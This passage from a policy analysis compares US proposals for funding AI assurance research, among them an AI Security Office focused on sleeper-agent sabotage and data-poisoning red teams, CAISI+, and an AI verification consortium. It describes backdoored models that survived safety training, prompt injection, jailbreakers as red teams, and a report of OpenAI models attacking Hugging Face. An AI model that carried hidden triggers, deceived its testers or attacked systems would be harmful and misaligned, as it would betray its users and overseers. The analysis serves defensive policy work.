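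The money would have little protection in later years, because an agency that can move funds to assurance on its own authority can usually move them away again. Kraprayoon asks Congress to encourage faster research spending through language in the Commerce, Justice and Science appropriations bill. That bill funds the NSF and NIST, but the language would not cover DARPA, which gets its money from the defense bill. The language would also usually not be legally binding if Congress put it only in the committee report that accompanies the bill.

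An administration can quickly weaken a programme without closing it, as happened with CAISI. In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new head after four days, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The centre went on testing models but had little influence over decisions about them. A protected research budget would not have prevented the administration from removing the head or blocking publication.

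Kraprayoon asks Congress to protect the fellowship by name, but does not ask it to do the same for the consortium. Congress could give the consortium its own line, with a minimum amount, in both the defense bill and the bill that funds the NSF. The agencies would then have to spend that money on assurance, although Congress would still have to renew it each year.

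## The Institute for Progress proposal for an AI Security Office

The Institute for Progress (IFP) published a brief on 11 August 2025 that would put much of assurance research under one director in a new AI Security Office, whereas Kraprayoon would leave it inside existing agencies. The brief's author, Evan Miyazono, has a doctorate in applied physics and founded Atlas Computing, an AI research non-profit. His design is close to a new ARPA-style agency because the office would hire its own programme managers and pay outside teams to do most of the work. It would begin with a $250 million pilot and could grow into a programme costing billions.

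### Hidden behaviour as the starting point

IFP is mainly worried about sabotage. During development, a saboteur could turn a model into a sleeper agent that misbehaves only when triggered. They could do this by altering the training data, interfering with the training process or compromising the computers the model runs on. The model could still pass ordinary tests, since testers would be unlikely to find the trigger by chance. One of IFP's examples is a military model that becomes unreliable, or unusually dovish, whenever someone mentions a particular city.

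The main evidence is a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a model to write code with hidden flaws only when a condition was met, such as the year being 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety methods. This showed that planted behaviour is hard to remove, but the researchers controlled the training themselves, so it did not show that an outsider could plant such behaviour in a leading company's model. IFP also points to Russian websites that publish propaganda to influence AI training data. These sites are evidence of motive, although slanting a model's answers is probably easier than installing a precise trigger.

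IFP calls sleeper agents the "best representative problem" in AI security. It argues that nobody knows how to detect or prevent them, and that an attack could occur at several stages of development. A full defence would have to establish whether what a model has learned is trustworthy, and protect the data, the training process and the hardware together. IFP suggests that solving this problem alone might "radically improve" the security and reliability of AI.

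The Institute for Progress overstates how little researchers know. It praises TrojAI, an IARPA programme that develops ways to detect hidden triggers, for addressing "exactly the right problem", but says the programme is too small and works too little with the companies that build the leading models. This is an argument for more money and better access, which a larger IARPA programme could also provide.

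IFP argues for a single effort because each leading company has too few security specialists to develop all the necessary tools itself. A shared programme could build one set for everyone. Non-profit research groups are too small and depend on philanthropy. IFP thinks CAISI may lack the mandate, money and structure for basic security research.

### How the office would work

The secretaries of defense and commerce would create the office by signing a memorandum of agreement. (The administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Together they would choose a director, who would hire the programme managers, control the budget and certify AI models. A deputy on loan from DARPA would select the research teams and run the competitions between them. A second deputy, on loan from NIST, would work with AI companies and standards bodies.

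The Institute for Progress would keep the office below 200 full-time staff and send about 80% of the work to outside organisations, through other transaction agreements and prize contests. Nearly 200 staff would be a lot for the pilot, since all of DARPA has only about 250 government staff, but would make more sense for the later expansion. The office would also have a branch in Silicon Valley, because the institute considers DARPA too far from the leading companies and wants to recruit people who won't move to the east coast.

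The deputy secretary of defense would chair an executive committee that meets every quarter. Its other two members would be the director of NIST and the deputy national security adviser for cyber and emerging technology. IFP describes the committee's role as review, not management, but gives it binding majority votes on new projects and on moving money between existing ones. The other two members could therefore outvote the deputy secretary on how to spend Pentagon money. A deputy secretary is unlikely to accept that, especially if the department provides most of the $250 million.

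Each year, the office would send a classified report on its performance and budget to both armed services committees and the House committee on competition with China. The science and commerce committees would get an unclassified technical report. IFP leaves out the appropriations committees, which would decide whether to give the office more money.

IFP suggests that the attackers, or red teams, could include the National Security Agency (NSA), established security companies and less conventional recruits, such as pseudonymous social media users who are good at getting around models' safeguards. The defenders, or blue teams, might include national laboratories, independent safety groups and the safety teams at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. This is a much wider range of participants than in AI Forge, though paying an AI company's own safety team might subsidise work it already does.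 The pseudonymous recruits would be hard to use on classified work because the government must know who someone is to grant a security clearance.

Certification would take the office beyond research. IFP doesn't say what a certificate would mean, what test a model would have to pass or who would require certification. It says the programme would improve security without slowing companies through regulation. But if the Pentagon bought only certified models, companies would need a certificate to sell to it. If, as IFP says, nobody can yet detect sleeper agents, the office couldn't certify that a model was free of them.

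### The $250 million pilot

The pilot has seven tasks. A red team would survey ways to attack American AI systems, and a blue team would survey ways to defend them. The red team would plant harmless but detectable changes in sources of training data, which the blue team would try to find and block. The red team would also try to get into the leading companies' systems and reach their model weights, while the blue team advised the companies on computer, physical and personnel security. The seventh task is to forecast how civilian and military bodies will use AI in the near future and where that will make them vulnerable. It would include a tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis.

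| Day | What would happen |
|---|---|
| 0 | The secretaries sign the memorandum and nominate the director and deputies |
| 30 | The departments provide $250 million, the leaders take office and the office calls for proposals |
| 60 | The office makes its awards, and the red teams begin altering training data |
| 150 | The red teams carry out a pre-scheduled attack, and the teams finish classified surveys |
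| 180 | The red teams demonstrate their changes in released models, the office publishes summaries of the surveys and the committee reviews the budget |

Two organisations would work on each task and receive $10 million each, for a total of $140 million. Each of these awards would be nearly seven times the first-round limit for an AI Forge project. Three further awards of $15 million each, or $45 million, would pay for secure computing clusters and prototype data centres with strong protection against state hackers. The awards total $185 million, which leaves $65 million of the budget unexplained. If outside organisations received 80% of the budget, or $200 million, $15 million of the unexplained $65 million would pay for more outside work and $50 million would run the office.

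Only two of the seven tasks directly concern planting or stopping hidden changes in training data. At $10 million for each organisation, these tasks would get $40 million, or 16% of the pilot's budget. No blue team would have to determine whether a finished model was a sleeper agent. IFP leaves detecting backdoors in models to the later expansion. The pilot could therefore meet all its goals without making progress on the problem in the brief's title.

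The timetable is also very optimistic. The office would have 30 days to receive proposals, judge them and sign 17 agreements. DARPA took about ten months just to launch AI Forge. The red teams would then have 120 days to alter training data, wait for a company to train a model on it and release the model, and show the effect. That might work if a company agreed to make a small adjustment to an existing model using the altered data. It would be much harder with a new leading model, whose developers may have collected their data long before the 120 days began.

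IFP would judge the pilot by the quality of the surveys and the tabletop exercise, the effectiveness of the data poisoning and the value of the pre-scheduled attack. None of these criteria is numerical, and none measures whether a company became harder to attack. Scoring the data-poisoning contest is also a problem, because if the blue teams blocked every change, the red teams would have no successful changes to show on day 180, even though this would be the best result for security.

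If the pilot went well, IFP would ask Congress for a programme costing several billion dollars. IFP outlines goals for the programme's first three years. The work would expand to personnel, supply chains, hardware, software infrastructure, data collection, training and the models in use. Investigators would check the backgrounds of company employees who handle training data. Engineers would build ways to verify that a computer was running only the work its owner intended, and would try to prove mathematically that important software was secure. Red teams would plant harmless code words in real leading models. IFP doesn't say how the money would be divided among these areas, and says the pilot should set the final objectives.

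### Eligible Receiver, the exercise behind the pilot

IFP models the pilot loosely on Eligible Receiver 97, a secret exercise that the Pentagon ran in June 1997. A red team from the NSA played forces from North Korea, Iran and Cuba trying to make the United States change its policies towards their countries. In the scenario, they attacked power grids and emergency telephone lines in eight American cities, then the military's communications. An interagency blue team recommended how to respond.

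The attack on the cities was a tabletop game, but according to Security Magazine's *Four Days in June*, the intrusion into computers at US Pacific Command was real. The red team used ordinary equipment and tools anyone could find on the internet. *Eligible Receiver 97* (Martelle, 2018) draws on declassified records to describe a third part of the exercise, with mock physical attacks. Participants playing North Korean special forces seized a real ship at sea, and the scenario included hostages at satellite tracking stations in Guam and Hawaii. One red team leader later said the defenders were "on the run" by the third day, although his side had done only about 30% of what it could.

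Partly because of the Eligible Receiver exercise, the Pentagon set up its first joint command for defending computer networks in December 1998. The command reported to the deputy secretary of defense and eventually became part of US Cyber Command. A real intrusion that the military discovered in 1998, which it called Solar Sunrise, also contributed. According to a briefing by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the intrusion confirmed the exercise's findings, and legal issues remained unresolved. In E&E News' *A cyber wake-up call rings on after 18 years*, the Stanford cybersecurity scholar Herb Lin says the exercise was useful because it got the attention of people who had been ignoring the problem.

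A dramatic exercise might do the same for AI. But engineers largely knew how to fix the weaknesses the red team exposed in 1997, by updating software, monitoring networks and putting someone in charge, whereas sleeper agents are partly an unsolved scientific problem. An exercise could persuade Congress to fund the research still needed to solve it.

In the two exercises, the Pentagon could authorise an attack on its own computers, and the power companies faced only an imaginary attack. IFP wants red teams to try to break into private AI companies, which would normally be a crime without the companies' permission. A pre-scheduled exercise implies that the companies would agree, but IFP doesn't propose terms for access, liability or confidentiality. Companies might allow attacks only on systems they expected to hold up, which would make the companies look safer than they were.

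### Can a memorandum create the director's job?

The brief is inconsistent about how the director would be appointed. The two secretaries would choose the director, who would be in office by day 30, but the deputies could also pick an interim director to serve until the Senate confirmed a permanent one. A memorandum between two secretaries can't create a Senate-confirmed position or nominate someone to fill it. Under the Constitution, Congress must create by law any such office that the Constitution doesn't itself mention, and only the president can nominate someone for Senate confirmation.

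The director's proposed rank is also incompatible with Senate confirmation. IFP places the director in the Senior Executive Service, the top federal managers just below Senate-confirmed officials, and by law that service excludes jobs that require confirmation. If the post did require confirmation, the memorandum could not easily let the deputies choose an acting director, because a federal law on vacancies normally determines who may fill such a post temporarily.

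Dropping Senate confirmation would solve most of these problems. The Constitution allows Congress to let department heads appoint lesser officers, and the law already lets the secretaries hire senior executives. One secretary could appoint the director after consulting the other, and the director could report to a Senate-confirmed official. The deputies could be DARPA and NIST employees on temporary assignment. The director would then have only the powers that the secretaries already held and could delegate.

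The memorandum also can't grant other transaction authority, so DARPA or NIST would have to sign the office's agreements. The office would also have to follow its parent departments' rules on hiring, spending and secrecy. IFP says a new structure would avoid the "red tape of existing organizations", but without a statute the office would still face much of it, possibly from two departments.

### Can two departments share an account?

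IFP wants the director to control a single account, funded by both departments, from which the participating agencies could draw. Under the U.S. Code's *Money and Finance* title, an agency can move money from one appropriation account to another, or into a working fund, "only when authorized by law". Transferred money also keeps its original purpose and restrictions unless Congress specifically provides otherwise. Even with permission to pool the funds, the director might have to track the defense money separately and spend it only on defense.

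The Economy Act, part of the same title, offers a partial alternative. It lets one agency order goods or services from another if the ordering agency has the money, decides that the order is in the government's interest and concludes that a company couldn't supply them as cheaply or conveniently. The other agency must be able to provide them itself or obtain them by contract. Commerce could, for instance, pay DARPA $20 million to run a specific test of data poisoning.

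An order of this kind is a purchase and doesn't create a shared budget. If DARPA spent only $17 million on the test, it would have to return the other $3 million. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, has ruled that keeping such a surplus would improperly add to an agency's appropriation. Orders must also be specific. GAO's *Expired Funds and Interagency Agreements between GovWorks and the Department of Defense* (2007) criticises the Pentagon for "parking" money with a federal contracting office under vague agreements. An order for "$100 million of AI security research" would probably also be too vague. The director would therefore lose the freedom to move money quickly from a failing project to a promising one, and that freedom is a main reason for copying DARPA.

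In the 2004 appropriations act, Congress also barred agencies from jointly financing interagency boards, commissions, committees "or similar groups" without its specific approval, and it has often repeated the restriction since. The Department of Justice had to consider the 2004 restriction when several agencies planned to pay for two counter-terrorism centres. An office with its own staff and contracts may not count as a similar group, but government lawyers would have to settle the question before the departments paid in.

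Congress could solve these problems with a few lines in an appropriations act. A spending bill introduced for fiscal year 2026 has wording that could serve as a model. It would put $21 million in a fund for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that reviews foreign purchases of American companies. The committee's chair could transfer money from the fund to any member agency once the House and Senate appropriations committees approved. An AI Security Office could have the same arrangement with a larger sum.

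IFP's timetable would be hard to meet. Congress rarely passes such a provision within 30 days, and the law wouldn't remove every delay. According to the U.S. Code's notes, a 1989 rule, since moved to the title on the armed forces, required the secretary of defense to report to the defense committees at least 30 days before any transfer of military money to another department under a later law. To meet IFP's timetable under such a rule, the secretary would have to report on the day the memorandum was signed. The Pentagon also usually can't begin new programmes while the government is running on a stopgap funding law, as it often is in the autumn.

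A memorandum could still support a more modest pilot. Each department could keep its own money, sign its own agreements and follow a joint research plan, with the director coordinating both departments. This would probably be lawful and could start fairly soon, but it would look much more like AI Forge than a new agency. The $250 million would be hard to find in existing budgets, since it equals nearly 6% of DARPA's 2026 budget.

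### An earlier joint office

Commerce and the Pentagon have run an office like this before. In 1994 the president directed them to merge their separate weather satellite programmes. Together with NASA, they set up a joint office under a memorandum of agreement, overseen by a three-member executive committee. The programme, known as NPOESS, lasted more than a decade, so a memorandum can evidently support a large joint programme when the White House orders it and Congress funds it.

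When the programme began, officials expected it to cost $6.5 billion. By 2009 the estimate was $13.95 billion, with perhaps another $1 billion to come, and the launch of the first main satellite had slipped from 2009 to 2014. GAO's *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2009) attributes much of the recent cost and delay to technical problems with two sensors, but also finds that the executive committee was ineffective.

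The committee's Pentagon member, the under secretary in charge of acquisitions, had never attended a meeting. He sent the under secretary of the Air Force but kept the power to make decisions. Those at a meeting could therefore reach an agreement that the Pentagon later rejected, as happened with the programme's basic plan for cost and schedule. Several months of renegotiation followed. The agencies then spent more than a year revising their memorandum, mainly because they disagreed about whether the under secretary had to "consult" or "coordinate" with the rest of the committee.

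The committee was also poor at following up. GAO identified 18 tasks in the committee's minutes from March 2007 to December 2008, and only seven were clearly finished. GAO again criticised the interagency management in *Polar-Orbiting Environmental Satellites* (2010). According to GAO, the White House disbanded the joint programme in February 2010, and the Pentagon and the Commerce Department's weather agency went back to buying satellites separately.

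IFP's committee has the same weakness, because a deputy secretary of defense helps run the entire department and would often have to send someone else. Funding research is very different from building satellites, since an AI office's agreements would be much smaller and it could cancel one project without interrupting a service like weather forecasting. Even so, the memorandum should at least say that any substitute can make binding decisions. It would be safer to give one department the final say over the budget and let the other advise.

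### Can one threat represent AI assurance?

Milestones for interpretability are hard to write, but starting with sleeper agents makes this easier because the red team that plants the behaviour knows which models have it. Suppose the red team gives the defenders 40 models, 20 of which have a hidden trigger. If the defenders identify 18 of those 20 and wrongly flag one of the 20 clean models, their detection rate is 90% and their false alarm rate is 5%. A programme manager could set targets for both rates and stop funding methods that missed them.

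A tool that finds the internal cause of one hidden behaviour might also help researchers find others, including some that arose by accident. But success against planted triggers wouldn't guarantee this. Behaviour that a red team plants may leave clearer traces in a model than behaviour that develops gradually in ordinary training, and defenders who train on the red team's examples may only learn to recognise that team's habits.

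Many failures of AI systems involve no tampering during development. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in something the model reads. *Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research group, cites a report that OpenAI thinks prompt injection may never be "solved" for AI agents that browse the web. A programme that rid every model of hidden triggers would do almost nothing to prevent prompt injection.

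AI agents bring other risks because they can use tools and act without approval. The America First Policy Institute reports that, according to CAISI, security worries are already slowing the adoption of agents in government. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 appear to have done so without being sabotaged. Most of the research challenges in DARPA's *AI Forge Report* (2026) also apply to models that nobody has tampered with. So do the risks from interacting agents that Kraprayoon describes for the Federation of American Scientists.

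Sleeper agents are also a poor proxy for civilian assurance, because looking for a saboteur's trigger won't show a hospital how often a model gives bad advice. Even within national security, the pilot would concentrate on American companies, whereas Fist, also of IFP, had warned Congress about American organisations deploying agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek itself might have planted the behaviour in those models, and the office would have no access to the company or its training data.

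Sabotage is therefore a good subject for a first research programme, but a weak basis for an agency's mandate. IFP partly accepts this, since its proposed expansion would also cover control of AI systems and safeguards against misuse. If Congress funded only the pilot, however, the government would have an office for one kind of attack but still none for assurance.

### Reception and later policy

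IFP presented the office as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan item that led to AI Forge. The government chose AI Forge instead, with a much smaller budget. Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* describes two documents the White House issued in 2026, an executive order on AI innovation and security and a companion memorandum on AI in national security. There is no sign that either created Miyazono's office.

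The brief seems to have drawn no detailed public reply. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *16 concrete, ambitious AI project proposals*, announced the collection that includes the brief but didn't assess the office's design. The Institute for Progress has since rewritten the collection's introduction, which now invites anyone who wants to build one of the projects to get in touch, but it hasn't changed the plan for the office. The institute's later *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that DARPA and the NSF set up research programmes on verifying AI.

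## Proposals to enlarge the Center for AI Standards and Innovation

Congress could avoid many of the problems of a joint office by enlarging CAISI, which already tests unreleased models under agreements with AI companies. CAISI is very small. It received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Federation of American Scientists and the Institute for Progress have both proposed placing assurance research elsewhere, but they have also worked out what a larger CAISI would do and cost.

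### CAISI+

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes turning CAISI into "CAISI+", with separate directorates for evaluation, emergency response and research. The paper came out of the same fellowship as Kraprayoon's memo and uses budget figures from mid-2025.

The evaluation staff would test advanced models for dangerous abilities, deceptive or power-seeking behaviour, and possible use as weapons. The research staff would work on control, security and alignment (making a model pursue the aims its developers intend). CAISI+ would also fund research on these subjects. The federation hopes the results will become benchmarks and protocols that the whole industry trusts, as it trusts NIST's encryption standards.

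The emergency role is the most ambitious part of the plan. By law, the director of CAISI+ would be the principal AI-risk adviser to the president and the National Security Council, the president's forum for security policy. The director could put warnings in the President's Daily Brief, a summary of the most important intelligence, and contact the national security adviser directly. The director could also call emergency meetings of the council's senior committees, whose members include cabinet secretaries.

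At present, a warning from CAISI's testers would normally have to pass through NIST and the Commerce Department before it reached the president. A direct route to the president would stop officials from delaying or softening the warning. It could also disrupt the center's research, because the director would probably call on the experts running that research in an emergency.

CAISI+ would not automatically get new powers over companies. The federation suggests that the White House first study which powers the government lacks. These might include access to models for testing, or an incident-reporting system backed by subpoenas, like the one that accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board use. Until Congress granted such powers, CAISI+ would depend on voluntary agreements, as CAISI does now.

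### Secure computing and the cost of CAISI+

Some tests require direct access to a model's weights. CAISI+ would therefore have to run copies of companies' models on its own computers, which would make it a target for foreign intelligence services. It would also need secret data, for example to test whether a model could help someone design a nuclear weapon.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes a core facility with no connection to outside networks. The facility would meet Security Level 5, a standard from the research organisation RAND for protecting model weights against hostile states. CAISI+ would run less sensitive tests on the Energy Department's computers. The secure facility's cluster could be small, with perhaps 128 to 512 advanced chips. By comparison, Meta used 16,000 chips to train one version of its Llama 3.1 model.

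Securing the cluster would be much harder than obtaining the computing power. The federation cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI, which considers neither today's data centres nor the AI companies secure enough to prevent such theft. Building the facility would require new security research, so the cluster would itself be an assurance project. If that research failed, CAISI+ could not safely hold the weights, and the federation accepts that this would severely limit the agency's evaluations.

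The federation estimates that CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. The main needs are the secure facility and specialised staff. The federation recommends 80 to 150 technical employees. The Institute for Progress later used a full cost of about $350,000 per person for CAISI. At that rate, the technical staff would cost $28 million to $53 million a year, less than half the annual budget at either end of the range. The rest of the budget would have to pay for support staff, computing, security and any research by outside teams.

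For comparison, the federation puts the cost of building a standard Energy Department supercomputing facility at $400–600 million. CAISI+ would need far fewer chips, though the extra security could offset some of the savings. The federation wants Congress to authorise the centre initially for five years. Set-up and five years at the full annual budget would cost between $490 million and $1.05 billion.

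The proposal has better-developed safeguards for the money than most of the others. The Government Accountability Office would review the centre after three years, and the National Academies, which advise the government on science, would judge the quality of its technical work. The timetable is less convincing, because construction of the secure facility would begin 12 to 18 months into the plan, yet the centre would reach full capacity by early 2027. CAISI's regular funding had also not risen by November 2026.

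### The $84 million estimate

The Institute for Progress produced a more detailed budget in 2026, after Anthropic released Claude Mythos and OpenAI released GPT-5.5. Both models were much better than earlier ones at autonomous cyberattacks, and the institute thought the government had been largely unprepared for them. It listed the tasks that the AI Action Plan and the commerce secretary had given CAISI and estimated the staff each would need. It checked its figures with people at AI evaluation organisations and against staffing at similar bodies, such as Britain's AI Security Institute.

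The institute starts with a government salary of $195,200 and multiplies it by 1.8 to cover benefits and other costs, which gives about $351,000 per person. It applies this rate to everyone, so it overestimates the cost of administrators and underestimates the cost of senior researchers. The institute gives the first four amounts in the table. The others are reconstructed from its percentages and its later recommendation of 184 staff.

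| Item | Annual cost |
|---|---|
| Bringing AI expertise into government | $3.5 million |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million |
| Sharing findings and working on standards with industry and other countries | $10.2 million |
| Leadership and support staff | about $12.7 million |
| Other overheads, at 10% of staff costs | about $6.5 million |
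| Contracts and grants, at 10% of staff costs and overheads | about $7.1 million |
| Computing, at 8% of staff costs and overheads | about $5.7 million |
| **Total** | **about $84 million** |

This budget would pay for a much better testing centre, but it would not make CAISI a large funder of research. Contracts and grants would receive about $7 million, enough for only four AI Forge projects at the first-round limit, and that money is meant to bring in specialised expertise that CAISI lacks. The $3.5 million for expertise would include a small team to work with DARPA, whose programmes would presumably still pay for most of the research.

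The $84 million is within the Federation of American Scientists' range for the annual cost of CAISI+, but the two estimates cover different things. The institute does not include a facility secure against foreign states, and its computing budget of $5.7 million a year would not be enough to build one.

The institute compares the $84 million with CAISI's current $15 million, which includes $5 million from a loan as well as the regular appropriation. The Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for improvements to federal technology, lent CAISI $10 million for fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and the institute counts half of it in each year. Comparisons with Britain vary depending on whether they include the loan. Transformer includes it and says the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* leaves it out and puts CAISI's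 budget at about one-eighth of its British counterpart's.

The Institute for Progress says that a "limited" CAISI could run basic evaluations and write baseline standards for $26 million, but could not work with DARPA and would have little capacity to work with industry or other countries. The president requested $27 million for fiscal year 2027, which is close to the cost of this limited version. The institute notes that officials prepared the request before the release of Mythos and GPT-5.5.

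Congress could provide the remaining $57 million directly, or the commerce secretary could take some of it from NIST's main research account, which holds about $1.1 billion. The institute says about 70% of that account is flexible. Covering the full $57 million this way would take about 7% of the flexible money away from NIST's other laboratories. A NIST foundation, which Congress would have to create, could accept private donations for fellowships and partnerships. Other agencies could buy specific evaluations from CAISI under the Economy Act, but the institute does not expect these orders to fund even a limited CAISI.

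Representative Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to write CAISI into law, suggested a similar total. He told a House hearing in July 2026 that the center would eventually need closer to $100 million a year, FedScoop reported. At the same hearing, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, agreed that CAISI needed more resources, partly to recruit experts who could earn far more in industry, but he did not endorse a figure.

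### The AI Verification Consortium

In August 2026 the Institute for Progress proposed a larger role for CAISI in a report on AI systems that automate AI research. The report makes 23 recommendations, on subjects from company transparency to export controls. The institute now treats $84 million as the minimum funding for CAISI and recommends that CAISI's director have a direct line to a senior White House or cabinet official. It also proposes that CAISI place staff inside AI companies and pay the companies to do priority safety research.

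The institute also proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by CAISI and industry. Verification here means checking how someone else uses AI computing power without learning their secrets. For example, if the United States and China agreed to limit the most dangerous kinds of automated AI research, each would want proof that the other was complying, but neither would let foreign inspectors read its companies' code.

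Several techniques might help. Meters in a data centre could record how much power the chips use, which would give clues about whether they are training a model or answering customers' questions. A spot check could rerun a small sample of the centre's work to check whether the results match what the operator declared. Chips could have secure components that confirm certain facts about their use. A trusted AI system could inspect confidential records, report only whether the operator kept the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. None of these techniques is mature, and the institute estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on the problem.

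The consortium would set goals, give grants to technical teams and arrange for researchers to use advanced chips. Companies would donate many of these chips. Access to equipment is a serious obstacle because a single rack of the most advanced servers can cost over $3 million. The consortium would later coordinate construction of a pilot data centre to test whether the techniques work together at a reasonable cost.

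One idea is a contest in which each team would get a small computing cluster and make mock agreements with the others about how to use it. The organisers would award prizes to teams that cheated without being detected and to teams that proved another had cheated. Philanthropists could pay for the prizes. The format suits work on verification because each side in a real agreement would also have a reason to cheat.

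The institute says philanthropists could run the consortium without the government, but gives three reasons to include CAISI. Competing companies may not cooperate closely unless the government leads. Officials know what an international agreement would have to verify. Other parties would have more confidence in the technology if the government had taken part from the start.

DARPA and the NSF would run separate programmes beside the consortium. DARPA would build complete prototypes, drawing on its knowledge of national security. The institute cites Project Vela as a precedent, in which DARPA developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty. The NSF would fund the underlying science, possibly through X-Labs. The institute accepts some overlap because it wants several attempts at once.

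Verification covers only part of AI assurance. A meter might detect that a company was training a forbidden model, but it would not reveal why an approved model gave dangerous advice. The consortium could therefore succeed without advancing interpretability.

NIST's handling of its existing AI consortium is another reason for caution. The agency did not publish records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. The verification consortium would have more specific goals, but companies might contribute little unless someone reported publicly on what each had promised and delivered.

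None of the 23 recommendations is for the AI Security Office itself. The institute mentions it only as one of several promising ideas under the 13th, on cybersecurity. The institute hasn't abandoned the office, but CAISI now has the leading role in its plans.

### The case against CAISI

CAISI's duties come from the commerce secretary and the nonbinding recommendations of the AI Action Plan, not from statute. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and Transformer notes that neither they nor other agencies are legally obliged to follow CAISI's advice. In June 2026 the House science committee advanced Obernolte's bill to give CAISI a legal basis, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

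The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 the White House removed its director, Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic, with which the administration was feuding. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* reports. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head, according to Bennet's *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (2026). CAISI had three heads in about four months, and Raman was still doing both jobs in November. Such turnover would make a research programme lasting several years hard to run, because each new head could change its priorities.

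Limits on publication are a more direct threat to research. In May the Commerce Department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test new models, then removed the details from its website within a week. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) found no clear reason for the removal. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, halted the publication of assessments while they carried out a new executive order, according to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Some officials saw the halt as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing.

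Publication does not seem to have stopped completely. NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June, and has announced, under the centre's new name, guidance on handling incidents. Neither assesses an American company's model, and those assessments matter most to researchers studying how the leading systems fail. Security may justify keeping some results secret, such as instructions for breaking into a power grid. But if CAISI funded research that it could not publish, other teams could not check it or build on it, and the research would lose much of its value as a public good.

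In October the administration was planning to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. The Associated Press reported in November that the White House had recently asked officials at the centre to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Supporters think the arrangement could bring the centre more prominence and money.

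The Federation of American Scientists' plan for CAISI+ would also create a direct connection to the White House, with a law protecting the director's right to warn the president. Informal reporting lines, by contrast, give White House officials more influence over CAISI's staff without protecting those staff if they deliver bad news.

CAISI's work may also conflict with the Commerce Department's mission of promoting economic growth. A finding that delayed a profitable model could put CAISI at odds with the rest of the department. Transformer reports that some lawmakers have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or War departments. The Energy Department has supercomputers and long experience with national security research.

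A move would solve only some of these problems. The White House can remove a director or restrict publication in any department it controls, and the head of a new AI Security Office would be just as vulnerable. CAISI is more exposed to pressure than most research funders because it judges named companies' products, so its findings have immediate commercial and political consequences. Research placed in the same centre would be exposed to the same pressure.

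### Can a testing centre fund long-range research?

NIST describes CAISI's work as testing, "collaborative research" and helping industry develop voluntary standards. It does not mention grants to outside researchers. Congress could add a grant programme, and the strongest reason to do so is that good tests often depend on unsolved research problems. The Institute for Progress, for example, calls evaluating models for backdoors and resistance to attack an open research problem. CAISI's testers would see early which detection methods failed on new models, and could pay outside teams to develop better ones.

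CAISI also already has access to models, which a new agency would have to negotiate. Its agreements allow work in classified settings, according to NIST, and experts from across the government can take part. CAISI could sign research agreements with outside teams under NIST's other transaction authority.

The best argument against combining the two jobs is that urgent work tends to displace long-range work. CAISI may have only a few weeks to test a model before its release, while an interpretability project might produce nothing useful for five years. A director forced to choose would usually put staff and money into the test, often rightly. After enough releases, the research programme might have very little of either left. The emergency duties in CAISI+ would make this more likely.

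If CAISI paid AI companies to do safety research, as the Institute for Progress suggests, its independence could also suffer, because it would be judging the models of its own research partners. It would still need those companies' voluntary cooperation. It might lose both access to a model and a research partner after a harsh assessment, which would give it two reasons to be lenient. Funding only universities and non-profit groups would reduce this conflict of interest.

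The two jobs also call for different methods. Testers need consistent procedures so they can compare models. A DARPA programme manager is supposed to back several uncertain ideas and expect some to fail. CAISI could hire people for both jobs, but the two groups would need different managers and measures of success.

CAISI seems well suited to fund research on measurement, whose results its testers could use within a year or two, and less suited to lead basic research on how models work. For the basic research, CAISI could help arrange access to models while DARPA or the NSF chose and supervised the projects. AI Forge already divides the work roughly this way.

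If Congress put everything in CAISI, it would have to do more than provide the $84 million. A separate directorate would protect long-range research only if the head of CAISI could not move the directorate's money and staff to urgent tests. Congress could give the research its own programme line and require the directorate to publish unclassified results. Supporting ten outside teams at $3 million each would cost another $30 million a year, more than four times what the Institute for Progress's budget allows for all contracts and grants.

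## Proposals on the scale of billions of dollars

CAISI+ would cost at most about $1 billion over its first five years. A 2023 proposal for a central government project modelled on the Manhattan Project and a 2026 RAND analysis both involve much larger sums. The RAND analysis examines whether a $10 billion national investment in trustworthy, safe and secure AI could pay for itself.

### A Manhattan Project for AI safety

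The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* on 15 May 2023, expanding an essay that had appeared in Politico the week before. The foundation cited forecasts that AI would match a typical college graduate on most tasks by 2026. It thought the usual consultations between agencies and public comment periods would take too long.

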